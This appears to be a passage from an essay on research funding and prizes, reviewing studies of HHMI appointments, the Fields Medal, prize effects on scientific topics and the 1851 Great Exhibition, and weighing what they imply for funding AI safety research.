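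The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to those whose earlier records most resembled the appointees'. The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

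The comparison can't remove every difference. The Institute interviews candidates and may notice promise that a publication record doesn't show, and its scientists may also have had more money. Even so, tolerating failure should produce this pattern, because people who take more risks should have more hits and more flops.

Whether this trade-off would be worthwhile in AI safety depends on how much harm failures do. Suppose a researcher would normally produce 2 important results and 10 failures in a decade. At the same percentages, the freer funding would give her about 3.9 important results and 13.5 failures. If the failures are papers that nobody reads, they do no harm, and the funder gains almost two important results. If failures do harm, the extra ones outweigh this gain once the average failure does about 55% as much harm as an important result does good. Most failed safety research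 does far less harm than that, but a single accident in work with dangerous models could do that much. A funder could let researchers choose their topics but still require its approval for experiments of that sort.

The Institute also had more evidence on which to judge candidates. They had usually run their own laboratories for some years, whereas many people who apply for AI safety money have only a few papers or blog posts. A five-year appointment is a much larger commitment than the renewals that grant funds already offer for good work.

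Later work suggests that longer grants alone would do less. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed American academics about how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their research. Longer grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take on risky projects, and the effects were small. Researchers also strongly preferred more money to more time. The survey did not measure actual behaviour, but if its results are right, an AI safety funder could not expect a two-year grant to make someone on temporary contracts take more risks, because she would still need a publishable result for her next application.

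### After the Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, every four years to mathematicians under 40. It comes with only about 15,000 Canadian dollars, but winners can choose almost any job or collaborator. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied what winners did with this freedom by comparing them with contenders, meaning mathematicians who had won another leading prize but never the Fields Medal.

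The two groups were about equally productive before the medal. Afterwards, medallists published fewer papers, received fewer citations and supervised fewer students than the contenders. About half of the drop in papers came from medallists trying subjects far from their earlier work, where they needed time to learn.

A medallist who publishes less after taking up biology or economics may do more good there, and a count of papers would miss it. The comparison also can't measure any effect the medal had before anybody won it. If mathematicians under 40 work harder in the hope of winning, both the winners and the contenders did so.

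The result weakens the argument that an award should pay for a person's next project, because past success is a reason to expect more success only if the winner keeps doing similar work. Small AI safety prizes have barely changed winners' positions, so there is little reason to expect a drop in their output. The $1 million prizes that Chen proposed might change winners' careers more. A winner's move from alignment theory to advising governments could help or hurt, depending on which the field needed more, and a winner who used the fame to start an AI company might make things worse. A funder worried about this could spread the payments over several years on condition that the winner stays in the field, which would make the award a prestigious grant.

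### What happens to a subject after a prize

A prize can also affect people who don't win it. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and nearly all recognised scientific prizes. It matched each prizewinning topic with others that had been growing similarly, then compared them over the next five to ten years.

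| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Scientists who stayed | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| New star scientists | 47% more |

Differences in research funding did not explain the growth of prizewinning topics. Topics grew more when the prize belonged to a single discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. An AI safety prize could easily have all three features. But the judges may have chosen topics they could already tell were about to grow quickly, and matching on past growth can't rule this out.

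*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) found a similar result for the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, where juries gave medals to finished inventions. American patents in the winning technologies rose by about 40% relative to technologies exhibited without winning. The medals carried no money, and Moser and Nicholas attribute the increase mainly to publicity.

These are large effects for recognition awards. They come from other people learning what is possible or which subjects are respectable. AI safety is still fairly new to many university departments, so it might have more to gain from such awards than an established science.

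However, new entrants are drawn from other work. *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2018) found that after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute announced which scientists it had appointed, citations to papers on closely related subjects fell. An AI safety prize would enlarge the field if it drew people from elsewhere in machine learning. But if it mostly drew existing safety researchers towards the winner's approach, it would narrow the field, which is dangerous while nobody knows which approach will work.

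More papers also don't necessarily make AI safer. When a prize makes a branch of medicine grow by 40%, most of the extra work is probably harmless and some of it helps patients. But work on some safety topics, such as training models to follow instructions, also makes AI systems more useful and easier to sell. A prize for such work could attract many people who care only about those benefits. The judges would have to consider what newcomers would do with the topic as well as whether the winner's work was good.
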